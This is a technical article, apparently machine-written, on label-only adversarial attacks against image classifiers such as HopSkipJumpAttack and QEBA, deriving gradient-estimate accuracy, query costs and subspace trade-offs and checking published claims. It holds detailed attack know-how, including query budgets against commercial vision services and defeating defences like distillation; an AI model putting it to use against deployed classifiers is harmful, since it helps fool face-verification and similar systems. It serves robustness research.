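# Label-only attacks on image classifiers that estimate gradients in low-dimensional subspaces: error bounds, query cost and perturbation size

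## Attacking an image classifier through its labels alone

An image classifier computes a score for every class on a fixed list and outputs the class with the highest score as the image's label. An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets the label wrong. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) describe a network that correctly labels a picture of a tiger cat but labels it a bus after small changes to the pixel values. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one the attacker chose beforehand, which is harder. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, needed changes roughly ten times larger for targeted than for untargeted attacks at the same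 number of queries, where a query is one image sent to the classifier and one answer received.

How an attack works depends mostly on what the attacker can see. An attacker with full ("white-box") access has the model's weights and can compute the gradient, which is how the scores respond to every pixel. An attacker who sees only the scores can approximate the gradient by slightly changing one colour value at a time. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, put the number of queries this takes for a single 299×299 colour image at 536,406, two per colour value. An attacker who sees only the label cannot use this method, because a slight change to one colour value almost never changes the label. Attacks that use only the label are called label-only, hard-label or decision-based. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*,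 a survey of 164 attacks, also distinguish an intermediate case in which the service returns scores for the top few classes.

The label-only condition fits some real attackers, but in some experiments the researchers chose to impose it. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, say that cloud vision services and biometric systems often return only a final decision. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, write that commercial platforms typically give paying developers a confidence score, while end users, such as someone unlocking a phone by face, see only pass or fail. In their own test on the commercial face-comparison service Face++, they received a confidence score and kept only whether it exceeded 50%.

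### The difference function and the decision boundary

The attacks treated here start from a target image, which the finished adversarial example should resemble, and a source image, which already gets the label the attacker wants. In Li and colleagues' example for QEBA, the target image shows a cat and the source image a fish, and the attack should produce an image that looks like the cat but gets the label "fish". These terms are standard but awkward, since the target image does not belong to the class that a targeted attack aims for. For an untargeted attack, the source image doesn't need to show a different object. Chen and colleagues make one by blending random noise into the cat image until its label changes.

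The difference function S turns success into a single number. For a targeted attack,

S(x) = (score of the wanted class at x) − (highest score of any other class at x).

For an untargeted attack, S is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the original class. Both targeted and untargeted attacks succeed exactly where S is positive. From each query, the attacker learns only the sign of S(x), written φ(x), which is +1 if S(x) is positive and −1 otherwise. The decision boundary is the set of images where S equals zero, called boundary points. The attacker tries to find the image with φ = +1 that is closest to the target image.

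*Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) departs from this definition by subtracting only the score of the target image's true class. The two versions agree as long as no third class outscores the true one. When a third class has the highest score, the paper's S can be positive even though the classifier does not output the wanted label, so a query no longer reveals the sign of S.

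### One iteration of the loop

HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) and its successors repeat the same three steps. Before the first iteration, the attacker finds a boundary point by binary search on the straight line between the source and target images.

**Estimate the gradient.** The gradient of S at a boundary point is the direction in which S rises fastest, and it stands perpendicular to the boundary there. To estimate it, the attacker draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B of length one, places a test image (a probe) a small distance δ from the boundary point x along each, and queries all of them. The estimate is

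(1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b.

The gradient estimate is an average of the probe directions, with a plus sign for those that lead to the wanted label and a minus sign for the others. This works only near the boundary, because elsewhere nearly all the probes return the same label and the average gives no information about the gradient's direction. HSJA sets the probe radius δ to the current distance from the target image divided by the image dimension d. Even at the boundary the estimate is poor. With 100 probes on an ordinary ImageNet picture, its cosine similarity to the true gradient is about 0.02.

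The attacker moves from the boundary point in the estimated direction, into the region of the wanted label. In iteration t, HSJA first tries a step whose length is the current distance to the target image divided by √t. It then halves the step until the new image has the wanted label.

**Return to the boundary.** The step may well have moved the image further from the target image. The attacker now brings it closer by searching the line between the two images for the point where the label changes and moving there. Suppose the boundary is flat, the target lies 3 units behind it, and the current boundary point is 4 units from the boundary point nearest the target. The distance to the target is then 5. A step of 5 along the exact gradient, followed by the return, lands 1.5 units from that nearest point and 3.35 from the target. The next iteration reduces the distance to the target to about 3.1,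 and the minimum is 3.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and only two classes, a suitable choice of step sizes brings the loop to a point where the line from the target image meets the boundary at a right angle. This point may not be the nearest one on the whole boundary. They warn that a targeted attack, which starts from an arbitrary picture of the wanted class, may get stuck in a bad local minimum.

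For a colour image of 224×224 pixels, d = 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528. HSJA's first iteration uses 100 queries on probes to estimate the gradient. The step takes one query if the first length works, and one more each time the length is halved. The binary search stops when the remaining interval is shorter than d^(−3/2) of the line, which takes 26 halvings at one query each. The iteration therefore uses at least 127 queries, nearly four fifths of them for the gradient.

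Probes take up a growing share of HSJA's queries, because it uses 100·√t probes in iteration t. By iteration 25 it sends 500 probes and still needs only 26 queries for the search. A budget of 25,000 queries, the cap in HSJA's experiments, allows about fifty iterations. QEBA uses 100 probes in every iteration. In one run that Li and colleagues show for their nonlinear variant, the query count rises from 135 to 252, 369 and 486, or 117 at a time. If those are successive iterations, the step and the search together took 17 queries each time, so the search was presumably coarser than HSJA's formula prescribes.

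The binary search needs few queries because their number grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Each extra query halves the boundary offset θ, the distance from the true boundary that remains when the search stops. Few queries can be saved there, so the later attacks focus on the gradient estimate.

### Measuring the perturbation

Every image that this loop keeps already has the wanted label, so success is measured by how far the image still is from the target image. Perturbation size here means the Euclidean (l2) distance between the two, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences across all colour values. Several papers instead report the mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared distance divided by d. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and d = 150,528, the three thresholds in QEBA's experiments convert as follows.

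| MSE | l2 distance | Root-mean-square change per colour value, on the 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| 0.001 | 12.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.0001 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

A hundredfold drop in MSE is thus only a tenfold drop in distance, which matters when reading a plot with MSE on a logarithmic axis. In QEBA's illustrated ImageNet run, the changes to the image were hard to see once the MSE fell below 0.001.

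Distances cannot be compared directly between images of different sizes. Chen and colleagues report a median distance of 0.559 after 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, which contains 32×32 images, and equate it to just under 3 levels out of 255 per colour value. The same distance spread over a 224×224 image would be less than half a level per colour value.

### Why the number of queries matters

Attackers have practical reasons to use fewer queries, since services limit the rate of requests, charge for them, and may treat a burst of near-identical images as fraud. When Chen and colleagues wrote, Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, 25,000 queries take about 14 minutes and 1.2 million take about 11 hours.

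People who test the robustness of classifiers pay the same fees, and they have a further reason to care about label-only attacks. Some defences make gradients useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary much, so gradient-based attacks fail and the model looks robust. Defensive distillation, the best-known example, trains a network so that its scores saturate and its gradients vanish. Brendel and colleagues tried it on two small networks. A standard one-step gradient attack failed on both, but their label-only attack still found adversarial examples. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the median MSE was 0.0042, against 0.0036 for the undefended network. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.0000056 to 0.000013. They call the perturbation sizes fairly similar, which is reasonable for MNIST. It is a little generous for CIFAR-10, where the MSE more than doubled, though both perturbations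 there are tiny.

A label-only attack is a useful check of robustness because it depends on where the decision boundary is, not on how the scores behave around it. But the distance it reaches is only an upper bound on the true distance to the boundary. If a tester stops an inefficient attack early, the classifier looks more robust than it is. A more query-efficient attack gives a tighter bound from the same number of queries.

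### From random walks to smaller sampling spaces

Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, was the first label-only attack to work on large networks and natural photographs. It uses trial and error rather than estimating a gradient. The attacker starts with an image that has the wanted label, takes a small random step that keeps the distance to the target image constant, then takes a small step towards the target, and keeps the result only if the label is unchanged. The attacker tunes the size of the random step so that about half of these steps keep the wanted label.

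Boundary Attack's final perturbations were comparable in size to those of white-box attacks, but it took about 1.2 million queries per image to converge against the network ResNet-50. DeepFool, a white-box method, needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Li and colleagues later wrote that many attacks of this type need 100,000 queries or more. The number depends a good deal on when the attack is stopped. In an untargeted run illustrated in the Boundary Attack paper, the MSE had fallen to 0.00011 after 4,513 queries. The run continued past 200,000 queries, mostly to shrink a change that was already very small.

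The main idea of HSJA, which came out in 2019, was to use the answers that Boundary Attack discards. When a random step loses the wanted label, Boundary Attack rejects the step and the attacker learns nothing about where to go next. HSJA includes the same answer in its gradient estimate with a minus sign.

Almost all random directions in 150,528 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so QEBA (2020) draws its probes from a space of 9,408 dimensions. Li and colleagues tried three such spaces: low-resolution perturbations enlarged to full size, low-frequency patterns, and the main components of gradients taken from reference models that the attacker owns. NonLinear-BA (Li and colleagues, 2021) replaces these linear methods with a neural network that turns a short random vector into a full-size perturbation. *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation*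 (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) added a search for the right size of the space. Its attack, PSBA, tries larger and larger spaces and keeps the last one that still improved the average distance after 1,000 queries.

Xu and colleagues list more than a dozen other label-only attacks up to 2025, including some that search for the best direction outward from the target image and some that use only the geometry of the boundary. The attacks from HSJA to PSBA are more alike. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, classifies HSJA, QEBA and PSBA as gradient estimation methods, and Zhang and colleagues write the estimators of the whole series in one form. The attacker draws a random vector in an n-dimensional space, and a map f turns it into a probe. This literature calls f a projection, although it maps the small space into the large one. In HSJA, n equals d and f is the identity.

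## Estimating a gradient direction from yes-or-no answers

HSJA's gradient estimate at a boundary point x, called G from here on, is the average of B random probe directions, each multiplied by +1 or −1 depending on its label. HSJA draws the directions from the whole image space. Many later attacks keep this average but draw the directions from elsewhere. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026), for example, draws them from a latent space, a compressed description of images. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) notes that attacks of this kind typically need many queries to find the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

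Only the direction of G matters, because HSJA rescales it to length one before taking a step. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) makes the same point about attackers who see the classifier's scores. Cosine similarity to the true gradient is therefore the natural measure of how good the estimate is.

### Why the average points along the gradient

Suppose an image x has only two colour values, so it is a point in a plane, and the boundary is a horizontal line through x with the wanted label above it. The gradient then points straight up. The attacker sends four probes, at angles of 20°, 100°, 230° and 310° measured anticlockwise from the right. The probes at 20° and 100° land above the line and get a plus sign. The other two land below it and get a minus sign, which reverses their directions to 50° and 130°. The average of the four signed vectors is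 (0.19, 0.71), which is 15° from vertical and has a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the gradient.

The minus signs give every arrow an upward part. The sideways parts are as likely to point left as right, so they tend to cancel, while the upward parts add. As the number of probes grows, the average approaches a vertical arrow of length 2/π, about 0.64.

The same reasoning works in d dimensions. If a_b is the component of probe u_b along the gradient, then after the sign correction each probe contributes |a_b| along the gradient and a random amount in each of the d − 1 perpendicular directions. For a photograph, |a_b| is tiny and errors can build up in 150,527 perpendicular directions.

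### Accuracy when the boundary is flat

Suppose S is linear near x and x lies exactly on the boundary, so every label gives the correct sign of a_b. The squares of the d components of a unit vector add up to one, so each component has a root mean square of 1/√d. Its mean absolute value is slightly smaller, about √(2/(πd)), or 0.80/√d. With d = 150,528, this is 0.0021, so an average probe leaves the boundary plane at an angle of only 0.12°.

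The calculation is easiest if the B probes are perpendicular to one another. The sum of B perpendicular unit vectors has length √B, whatever signs they carry. Its component along the gradient is |a₁| + … + |a_B|, which averages 0.80·B/√d. Dividing one by the other gives

expected cosine = c_d · √(B/d), with c_d ≈ 0.80 and B at most d.

Li and colleagues prove this formula in the QEBA paper, but they place the constant only somewhere between 2/π and 1. Its exact value follows from a theorem by Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*:

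c_d = √d · Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d+1)/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The constant is 0.90 in two dimensions and within 0.002 of √(2/π) = 0.798 from a hundred dimensions on.

The theorem is about a related method, *Sign-OPT* (2019), which searches for the direction from the target image in which the boundary is nearest. The attacker tilts the current direction slightly and queries one image along the new direction, at the distance where the old one met the boundary. The label shows whether the boundary is nearer or farther in the new direction. Like HSJA, Sign-OPT sums random directions with plus or minus signs, so the same algebra applies to both.

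For 100 probes on a 224×224 colour image, the expected cosine is 0.798 · √(100/150,528) = 0.0206, so the estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, at an angle of 88.8°. Ma and colleagues also derive the mean of the squared cosine, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.0016, so nearly every batch of 100 probes gives a cosine between 0.016 and 0.025. The expected cosine is still ten times that of a single probe with the correct sign. It grows with the square root of B, so doubling it takes four times as many queries. Even with B = d, the largest number of mutually perpendicular probes the space can hold, the cosine is only 0.80 and the estimate is off by 37°.

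HSJA doesn't make its probes perpendicular but draws them independently. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, work out this case with probes from a normal distribution, which in high dimensions is almost the same as a random direction of fixed length. Measure everything in units of 1/√d. The average of the signed probes has a component of about 0.80 along the gradient. In each of the other d − 1 directions, it has a random error with variance 1/B, and together these errors have a squared length of about (d − 1)/B. The cosine is therefore roughly

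1 / √(1 + πd/(2B)).

For 100 probes this again gives 0.0206, because random directions in 150,528 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with typical cosines of about 0.003 between them. The QEBA paper's theorem assumes perpendicular probes while its algorithm draws independent ones, but this mismatch is harmless for the same reason. The two formulas differ noticeably only when B becomes comparable to d. At B = d, independent probes reach 0.62, compared with 0.80 for perpendicular ones, but the attacker can use more than d of them.

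The gradient direction is much easier to estimate for small images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and 100 independent probes give a cosine of 0.14, seven times the figure for ImageNet.

### What scores would save

An attacker who sees scores learns more from each probe than one who sees only labels. S is zero at the boundary point, so a single query gives S(x + δu)/δ, the size and sign of the gradient's component along u. Multiplying each perpendicular probe by its measured component and adding the results gives the exact projection of the gradient onto the space that the probes span. No vector in that space has a higher cosine similarity to the gradient, a result that Ma and colleagues cite from earlier work on score-based attacks. The cosine is about √(B/d), which is the label-only formula without the factor 0.80.

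To reach the same cosine, an attack that sees only labels therefore needs π/2 times as many queries as one that sees scores, or 57% more. The factor is the same for independent probes, where a plain average of score differences gives a cosine of 1/√(1 + d/B). The table applies these formulas to one gradient estimate with d = 150,528 and a flat boundary.

| Cosine similarity wanted | Queries with scores, perpendicular probes | Queries with labels, perpendicular probes | Queries with labels, independent probes |
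|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 60 | 95 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 1,505 | 2,364 | 2,388 |
| 0.5 | 37,632 | 59,112 | 78,816 |
| 0.9 | 121,928 | not reachable | about 1,008,000 |

Hiding the scores is a weak defence against this step of the attack. The attacker must first find the boundary, but there 100 labels give as good an estimate of the gradient direction as 64 scores. The number of dimensions hinders the attacker far more than the lack of scores.

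### Curvature

These formulas assume a flat boundary. If the boundary is curved, a probe nearly parallel to it can land on the wrong side. For example, let S = x₂ − x₁²/2, so that the boundary is a parabola and the gradient at the origin points straight up. A probe from the origin at 5° above the horizontal should get a plus sign. It does at a radius of 0.1, where S is 0.004, but at a radius of 0.2 the probe is below the parabola, so S is −0.002 and the sign is minus.

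Let β be the smoothness constant of S near x, so that moving a distance r changes the gradient by at most βr. The value of S at a probe differs from the linear prediction by at most βδ²/2. A label is certain to have the right sign if |a_b| exceeds βδ/(2‖∇S‖), where ‖∇S‖ is the length of the gradient. Otherwise it may be wrong. More labels are doubtful in high dimensions, because almost every probe direction is nearly parallel to the boundary.

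Chen and colleagues, who write L for β, prove that

cosine between the expected estimate and ∇S ≥ 1 − 9β²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²).

The expected estimate is what the attacker would get from infinitely many probes, so the theorem bounds the bias due to curvature but does not cover the random error of a finite batch. As δ shrinks, the bound approaches 1, but the cosine from 100 probes stays at 0.02.

Zhang and colleagues improve the constant from 9/8 to 1/2, and their general formula gives 1/8 when δ is very small. Suppose that the gradient could change by its own length over the current distance D to the target image, so that βD = ‖∇S‖, and that δ = D/d, as in HSJA. The factor d then cancels. With the constant 9/8, the bound guarantees only a cosine of at least −0.125, which is useless. It guarantees at least 0.5 with 1/2 and at least 0.875 with 1/8.

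Even the best of these is very pessimistic about a batch of 100 probes. Li and colleagues bound the expected cosine of B perpendicular probes directly. They show that curvature multiplies the flat-boundary value c_d·√(B/d) by at least

2(1 − w²)^((d−1)/2) − 1, with w = βδ/(2‖∇S‖).

In the same example, this factor is less than two millionths below 1, and it stays above 0.9 until δ is about 250 times HSJA's setting. So the probe radius only needs to shrink as 1/√d, whereas the bias theorem suggests 1/d.

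The two results differ because they count the error from a wrong sign differently. Chen and colleagues' proof can count the whole length of a probe as error if its sign is in doubt. Li and colleagues count only the probe's component along the gradient, and the sign is in doubt because this component is small. They can ignore the rest of the probe because the signed sum of B mutually perpendicular probes has length √B whichever signs are wrong. A systematic error perpendicular to the gradient would be noticeable only after the attacker had averaged away most of the random error, which takes far more than 100 probes.

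Experiments also suggest that curvature is a minor problem. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran HSJA on ordinary image classifiers with probe radii from D/d up to D, loosening the binary search in proportion, and the results hardly depended on the radius. For their own attack they chose a radius of δ = √d·D/100, because larger steps make noisy labels easier to read. For CIFAR-10, this is more than half the distance to the target image and about 1,700 times HSJA's setting. But they worked with MNIST and CIFAR-10, so large photographs could behave differently.

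### Missing the boundary by a little

A smaller δ reduces the error from curvature, but the attacker can't make δ as small as the computer's precision allows. The binary search stops a small distance θ from the boundary, on the side of the wanted label, so a probe gets a minus sign only if it moves back toward the boundary by more than θ. If δ is very small, no probe moves that far, and all the labels are the same.

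A probe of radius δ typically moves a distance of about δ/√d towards or away from the boundary, so this is the scale that θ must not exceed by much. HSJA sets

δ = D/d and θ = D·d^(−3/2).

With these settings, θ equals δ/√d exactly. Chen and colleagues chose δ proportional to 1/d because of their theorem on curvature, so θ had to shrink even faster as d grows. The extra precision takes only a few more search queries. For an image at a distance of 38.8 from the target (an MSE of 0.01), δ is 0.00026 and θ is 0.0000007. A probe of size δ changes a typical colour value by about 0.0002 of one level on the 0–255 scale, far less than an ordinary image file can record.

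In the analysis by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the offset multiplies the useful part of the estimate by exp(−dθ²/(2δ²)). The formula in their main text multiplies the offset by the spread of the probes, but their proof divides by it, which must be right because widely spread probes are less sensitive to an offset. At the largest offset that HSJA's settings allow, the factor is exp(−1/2), or 0.61. About 84 of 100 probes then get a plus sign, and the cosine on ImageNet falls from 0.0206 to 0.0125. If the attacker cut δ to a third without a finer search, the factor would be 0.011, and most batches of 100 probes would contain no minus signs.

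HSJA recovers part of this loss by subtracting the mean label φ̄ of the batch:

G′ = (1/(B − 1)) · Σ (φ(x + δu_b) − φ̄) · u_b.

With 84 plus signs and 16 minus signs, the original average is largely the unweighted sum of the probe directions, which is random and contains no information about the boundary. Subtracting the mean label, 0.68, leaves a weight of 0.32 on each of the 84 common answers and −1.68 on each of the 16 rare ones, which are more informative. The expected direction stays the same, and the random error shrinks by 27%. On a flat boundary, this brings the cosine back up from 0.0125 to 0.017.

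The correction needs no additional queries. Chen and colleagues prove that it reduces the variance once the expected mean label exceeds a threshold of order 1/√B, where B is the number of probes. For 100 probes, that is roughly a 55 to 45 split. When the labels split evenly, their mean is zero and the correction has no effect.

They also measured cosines on a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, at six points between iterations 10 and 60, with δ at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 times their proposed value. The proposed value had the highest average cosine. Subtracting the mean improved the estimate further, especially where δ was badly chosen and the labels were very uneven. It is unclear how far this supports HSJA's settings, because the description of the experiment gives the proposed δ as 10·√d times the search tolerance, while the main text prescribes √d times. If the tolerance was the same in both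 places, the radius that performed best was ten times the one in the main text. That would fit the calculation above, because at ten times the radius the offset causes a loss of at most half a per cent.

This is consistent with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that the radius hardly matters, because they kept the ratio of δ to θ fixed, so the loss from the offset was the same at every radius. The ratio seems to matter more than δ itself, and one more halving in the binary search improves it using a single query. In the worst case, with the mean label subtracted, the extra halving raises the cosine from 83% to 96% of its flat-boundary value. Without it, the attacker would need about 32% more probes for the same gain. This assumes that the computer stores the image with enough decimal places for the extra halving to have an effect.

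### Networks with kinks

The smoothness constant β does not fit the networks that these attacks usually target. Most of them contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the raw scores are linear functions of the image, so the gradient is constant, β is zero, and the flat-boundary formulas hold exactly. The gradient jumps where a unit switches, and no finite β can describe a jump. S has further kinks where a different competing class becomes the highest-scoring one.

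(The network usually converts its raw scores into probabilities, which are not linear in the image. This changes neither the labels nor the direction of the gradient at a boundary point, so the argument can use the raw scores.)

Zhang and colleagues say in a footnote that the smoothness assumption extends to kinks through Clarke's generalised gradient, which replaces the missing gradient with a set containing the gradients found arbitrarily close to the point and all weighted averages of them. This defines a generalised gradient at the kink, but the ordinary gradient still jumps by the same amount across it. Two images on either side can be arbitrarily close together and still have gradients a fixed distance apart. Strictly, the theorems therefore cover a ReLU network only if all the probes stay within a region where no unit switches, which is more likely with a small probe radius.

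The jumps are large enough for other attackers to exploit. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes how to reconstruct a network from its labels alone. The direction perpendicular to the boundary changes when a single unit switches, and the attacker compares the directions on the two sides of that change to work out the unit's sign.

Kinks may still do little harm to the gradient estimate, because the attack can succeed on a model that has no useful gradient anywhere. Chen and colleagues thresholded every pixel of the MNIST digits to 0 or 1 and classified the result with a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. The output of such a model changes only in jumps. With the threshold at 0.1, about 96% of HSJA's adversarial examples were within an l2 distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. With the threshold at 0.5, the model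 was harder to fool, and HSJA needed 3,000 queries to reach a median distance of 3. Boundary Attack's median distance was still 5 after 25,000 queries.

Chen and colleagues remark that "gradient direction" would need another definition here. The geometry suggests why the estimate still works. The model's answer changes only when some pixel crosses the threshold, so its decision boundary is made of flat pieces, each perpendicular to the axis of one pixel. At a typical boundary point, the labels of nearby probes depend only on which side of one piece they fall, just as they would for a linear S. The sign estimate needs a boundary that is nearly flat at the scale of the probes, but the underlying scores can be arbitrarily rough.

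## What a linear subspace gains and loses

HSJA's gradient estimate is poor because random errors build up in about 150,000 directions. In QEBA, the attacker chooses an n-dimensional subspace of image space before the attack starts and draws every probe from it, so errors can arise in only n − 1 directions. But the estimate can't contain any part of the gradient outside the subspace.

### Sampling through a matrix

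A matrix W with d rows and n columns describes the subspace. Each column is an image-sized vector of length one, and the columns are perpendicular to one another, which in matrix notation is WᵀW = I. To make a probe, the attacker draws a random vector v of length one with n entries and computes u = Wv, the sum of the columns weighted by the entries of v. Because the columns are orthonormal, u also has length one, and every direction within the subspace is equally likely. The estimate is the same signed average as before:

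G = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δWv_b) · Wv_b.

The captured share ρ measures how much of the gradient the subspace contains:

ρ = ‖Wᵀ∇S‖ / ‖∇S‖.

The numerator is the length of the gradient's component inside the subspace, so ρ is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the subspace. By Pythagoras, ρ² is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies inside the subspace, so a ρ of 0.5 means that a quarter lies inside and three quarters outside.

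Suppose an image has only three colour values and the gradient is (1, 2, 2), which has length 3. The gradient's projection onto the plane of the second and third values is (0, 2, 2), so ρ is √8/3, or about 0.94. Its projection onto the plane of the first and second values is (1, 2, 0), so ρ is √5/3, or about 0.75.

### QEBA's theorem

Li and colleagues prove in the QEBA paper that the expected cosine similarity between G and the true gradient is at most

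c_n · ρ · √(B/n)

and at least this value multiplied by the curvature factor from the full-space bound, with n in place of d:

2(1 − w²)^((n−1)/2) − 1, with w = βδ/(2‖∇S‖).

The constant c_n is the full-space constant with n in place of d, and it is also about 0.80. As the probe radius δ shrinks, the lower bound rises toward the upper bound, and the expected cosine approaches ρ·c_n·√(B/n).

The theorem assumes that x lies exactly on the boundary, that S is smooth near x with constant β, and that W has orthonormal columns. It also assumes that the vectors v₁, …, v_B are perpendicular to one another, so B is at most n.

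The limit follows from the full-space result in a few lines. Split the gradient into a part g inside the subspace, which has length ρ‖∇S‖, and a part perpendicular to the subspace. Since G lies inside, its inner product with ∇S equals its inner product with g. Dividing by the lengths gives

cos(G, ∇S) = ρ · cos(G, g).

Within the subspace, S is a function of n variables with gradient g. The full-space formula, applied in n dimensions, gives an expected cos(G, g) of c_n·√(B/n) as δ goes to zero. Multiplying by ρ completes the proof.

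The same argument shows that the lower bound needs a correction. Restricting S to the subspace shortens the gradient to ρ‖∇S‖ but doesn't necessarily reduce the curvature, so w should be βδ/(2ρ‖∇S‖). Li and colleagues use this form in their later paper on nonlinear projections. The randomness of W doesn't justify the original bound, although they say it does and describe that bound as slightly tighter. Suppose S curves downwards equally in every direction and ρ is 0.5. For small δ, the loss from curvature is then twice what the original bound allows, whether or not W is random. The correction hardly matters in practice, since even the corrected loss is below a millionth in the earlier curvature example with HSJA's probe radius.

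One of QEBA's three subspaces violates the assumption WᵀW = I, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. The other two use low-frequency patterns and principal components, which are orthonormal. For the third, the attacker enlarges a low-resolution perturbation by bilinear interpolation. This spreads each small pixel over the area of its neighbours, so the columns of W overlap. At QEBA's fourfold enlargement, W stretches the smoothest patterns roughly three times as much as the roughest ones. The probes therefore favour smooth patterns, which helps if the gradient is also smooth.

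### When a subspace helps

For the same number of probes, the constants c_n and c_d nearly cancel, and the cosine in the subspace divided by the cosine in the full space is

ρ · √(d/n).

The subspace therefore improves the estimate only if ρ² exceeds n/d. Here ρ² is the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies in the subspace, and n/d is the fraction of the dimensions that the attacker keeps.

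In the three-value example, n/d is 2/3. The first plane passes because its ρ² of 8/9 is above that value, while the second fails with a ρ² of 5/9. With a single probe, the expected cosine is 0.50 in the full space, 0.60 in the first plane and 0.47 in the second, so an attacker who picks the second plane does worse than one who doesn't restrict the probes.

The effect on query cost is the square of the effect on the cosine, because the cosine grows with √B. To reach a given low cosine s, the attacker needs about (π/2)·s²·d probes in the full space and (π/2)·s²·n/ρ² in the subspace. The subspace divides the cost by

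ρ²d/n.

At low accuracy, an n-dimensional subspace behaves like a full image space with n/ρ² dimensions, so halving n doesn't help if it also halves ρ².

A subspace chosen at random gains nothing. Li and colleagues note that its ρ is about √(n/d), which is the break-even value. For n = 9,408 and d = 150,528, that is 0.25, with a standard deviation below 0.002, so a random draw is unlikely to do much better. A random direction in a random subspace is also a random direction in image space, so the cosine from the first n perpendicular probes has the same distribution as in the full space. The attacker also gives up the chance to improve the cosine further with directions outside the subspace. A subspace helps only when it is chosen using prior knowledge about the gradient, such as that it is smooth or that it resembles the gradients of reference models.

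The attacker can't calculate ρ for the classifier under attack because that requires the classifier's gradient. The attacker can estimate ρ from a reference model, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how similar the two models are.

A subspace that passes the break-even test also makes the attack less sensitive to curvature and to errors in the binary search. In the subspace, a probe of radius δ typically moves about ρδ/√n towards or away from the boundary. This is more than the full-space distance of δ/√d exactly when ρ² exceeds n/d. With ρ = 0.5 and n = d/16, the probe moves twice as far, so the same boundary offset θ changes fewer labels. At the largest offset that HSJA's settings allow, the useful part of the estimate keeps 88% of its value, compared with 61% in the full space.

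### The 9,408-dimension example

QEBA's experiments on ImageNet reduce each side of the image by a factor of four, from 224 to 56 pixels. That leaves n = 3 × 56 × 56 = 9,408, or d/16. Li and colleagues report that they "can reach ρ=0.5" with this dimension. The break-even value is 0.25, so the subspace passes comfortably. For 100 probes, the formula gives

0.798 · 0.5 · √(100/9,408) = 0.041,

which is twice the full-space value of 0.0206. The query saving is 0.25 × 16, or fourfold: HSJA would need 400 probes to get an equally good estimate. In terms of dimensions, n/ρ² is 37,632, the number of colour values in a 112×112 image. An attacker who samples from this subspace estimates the gradient of a 224×224 image about as well as HSJA would estimate that of an image half as wide and half as high.

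The QEBA paper, however, gives the cosine for this example as "around 0.06", both in the preprint and in the version Li and colleagues published at the computer vision conference CVPR. This doesn't fit their theorem, which gives only 0.052 even if c_n is 1, the largest value they allow. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the cosine of a single batch of 100 probes has a standard deviation of about 0.003.

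The most plausible explanation is that 0.5 is the captured share of the squared length. In that case ρ would be √0.5, or 0.71, the formula would give 0.058, which rounds to 0.06, and the query saving would be eightfold. But the paper explicitly defines ρ as a ratio of lengths, which makes the saving fourfold.

Later measurements don't support the higher figure. In the paper on nonlinear projections, Li and colleagues plot the cosines they measured during attacks on an ImageNet classifier, including attacks with all three QEBA subspaces. The vertical axis is marked only up to 0.03. If a low captured share were the only reason for the low cosines, a cosine of 0.03 from 100 probes would mean a ρ of 0.36 and a saving of about twofold. Using points slightly off the boundary would also lower the cosine, so ρ could be higher. Still, a fourfold saving looks more optimistic than cautious for ImageNet.

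### The ceiling on accuracy

The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient can't exceed ρ, however many queries the attacker makes. This follows from the identity in the proof above, cos(G, ∇S) = ρ·cos(G, g), because cos(G, g) is at most 1. Zhang and colleagues state this bound as a lemma for any vector in the subspace. They also show that it is attainable in principle, because the expected estimate has a cosine of exactly ρ if the boundary is flat and the projection is linear. At ρ = 0.5, the best possible estimate is 60° from the true gradient.

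To see how quickly the attacker approaches the ceiling, it is better to use independent probes, since there can be more than n of them. Replacing d by n in the full-space formula and multiplying by ρ gives

cosine ≈ ρ / √(1 + πn/(2B)).

Solving for the number of probes needed to reach a cosine of s gives

B ≈ (πn/2) · s²/(ρ² − s²).

As s approaches ρ, the denominator goes to zero and the number of queries needed grows without limit. The table compares the full 150,528-dimensional space with QEBA's subspace for one gradient estimate on a flat boundary.

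| Cosine similarity wanted | Probes in the full space | Probes in the subspace (n = 9,408, ρ = 0.5) | Full space divided by subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 379 | 95 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 2,388 | 616 | 3.9 |
| 0.2 | 9,852 | 2,815 | 3.5 |
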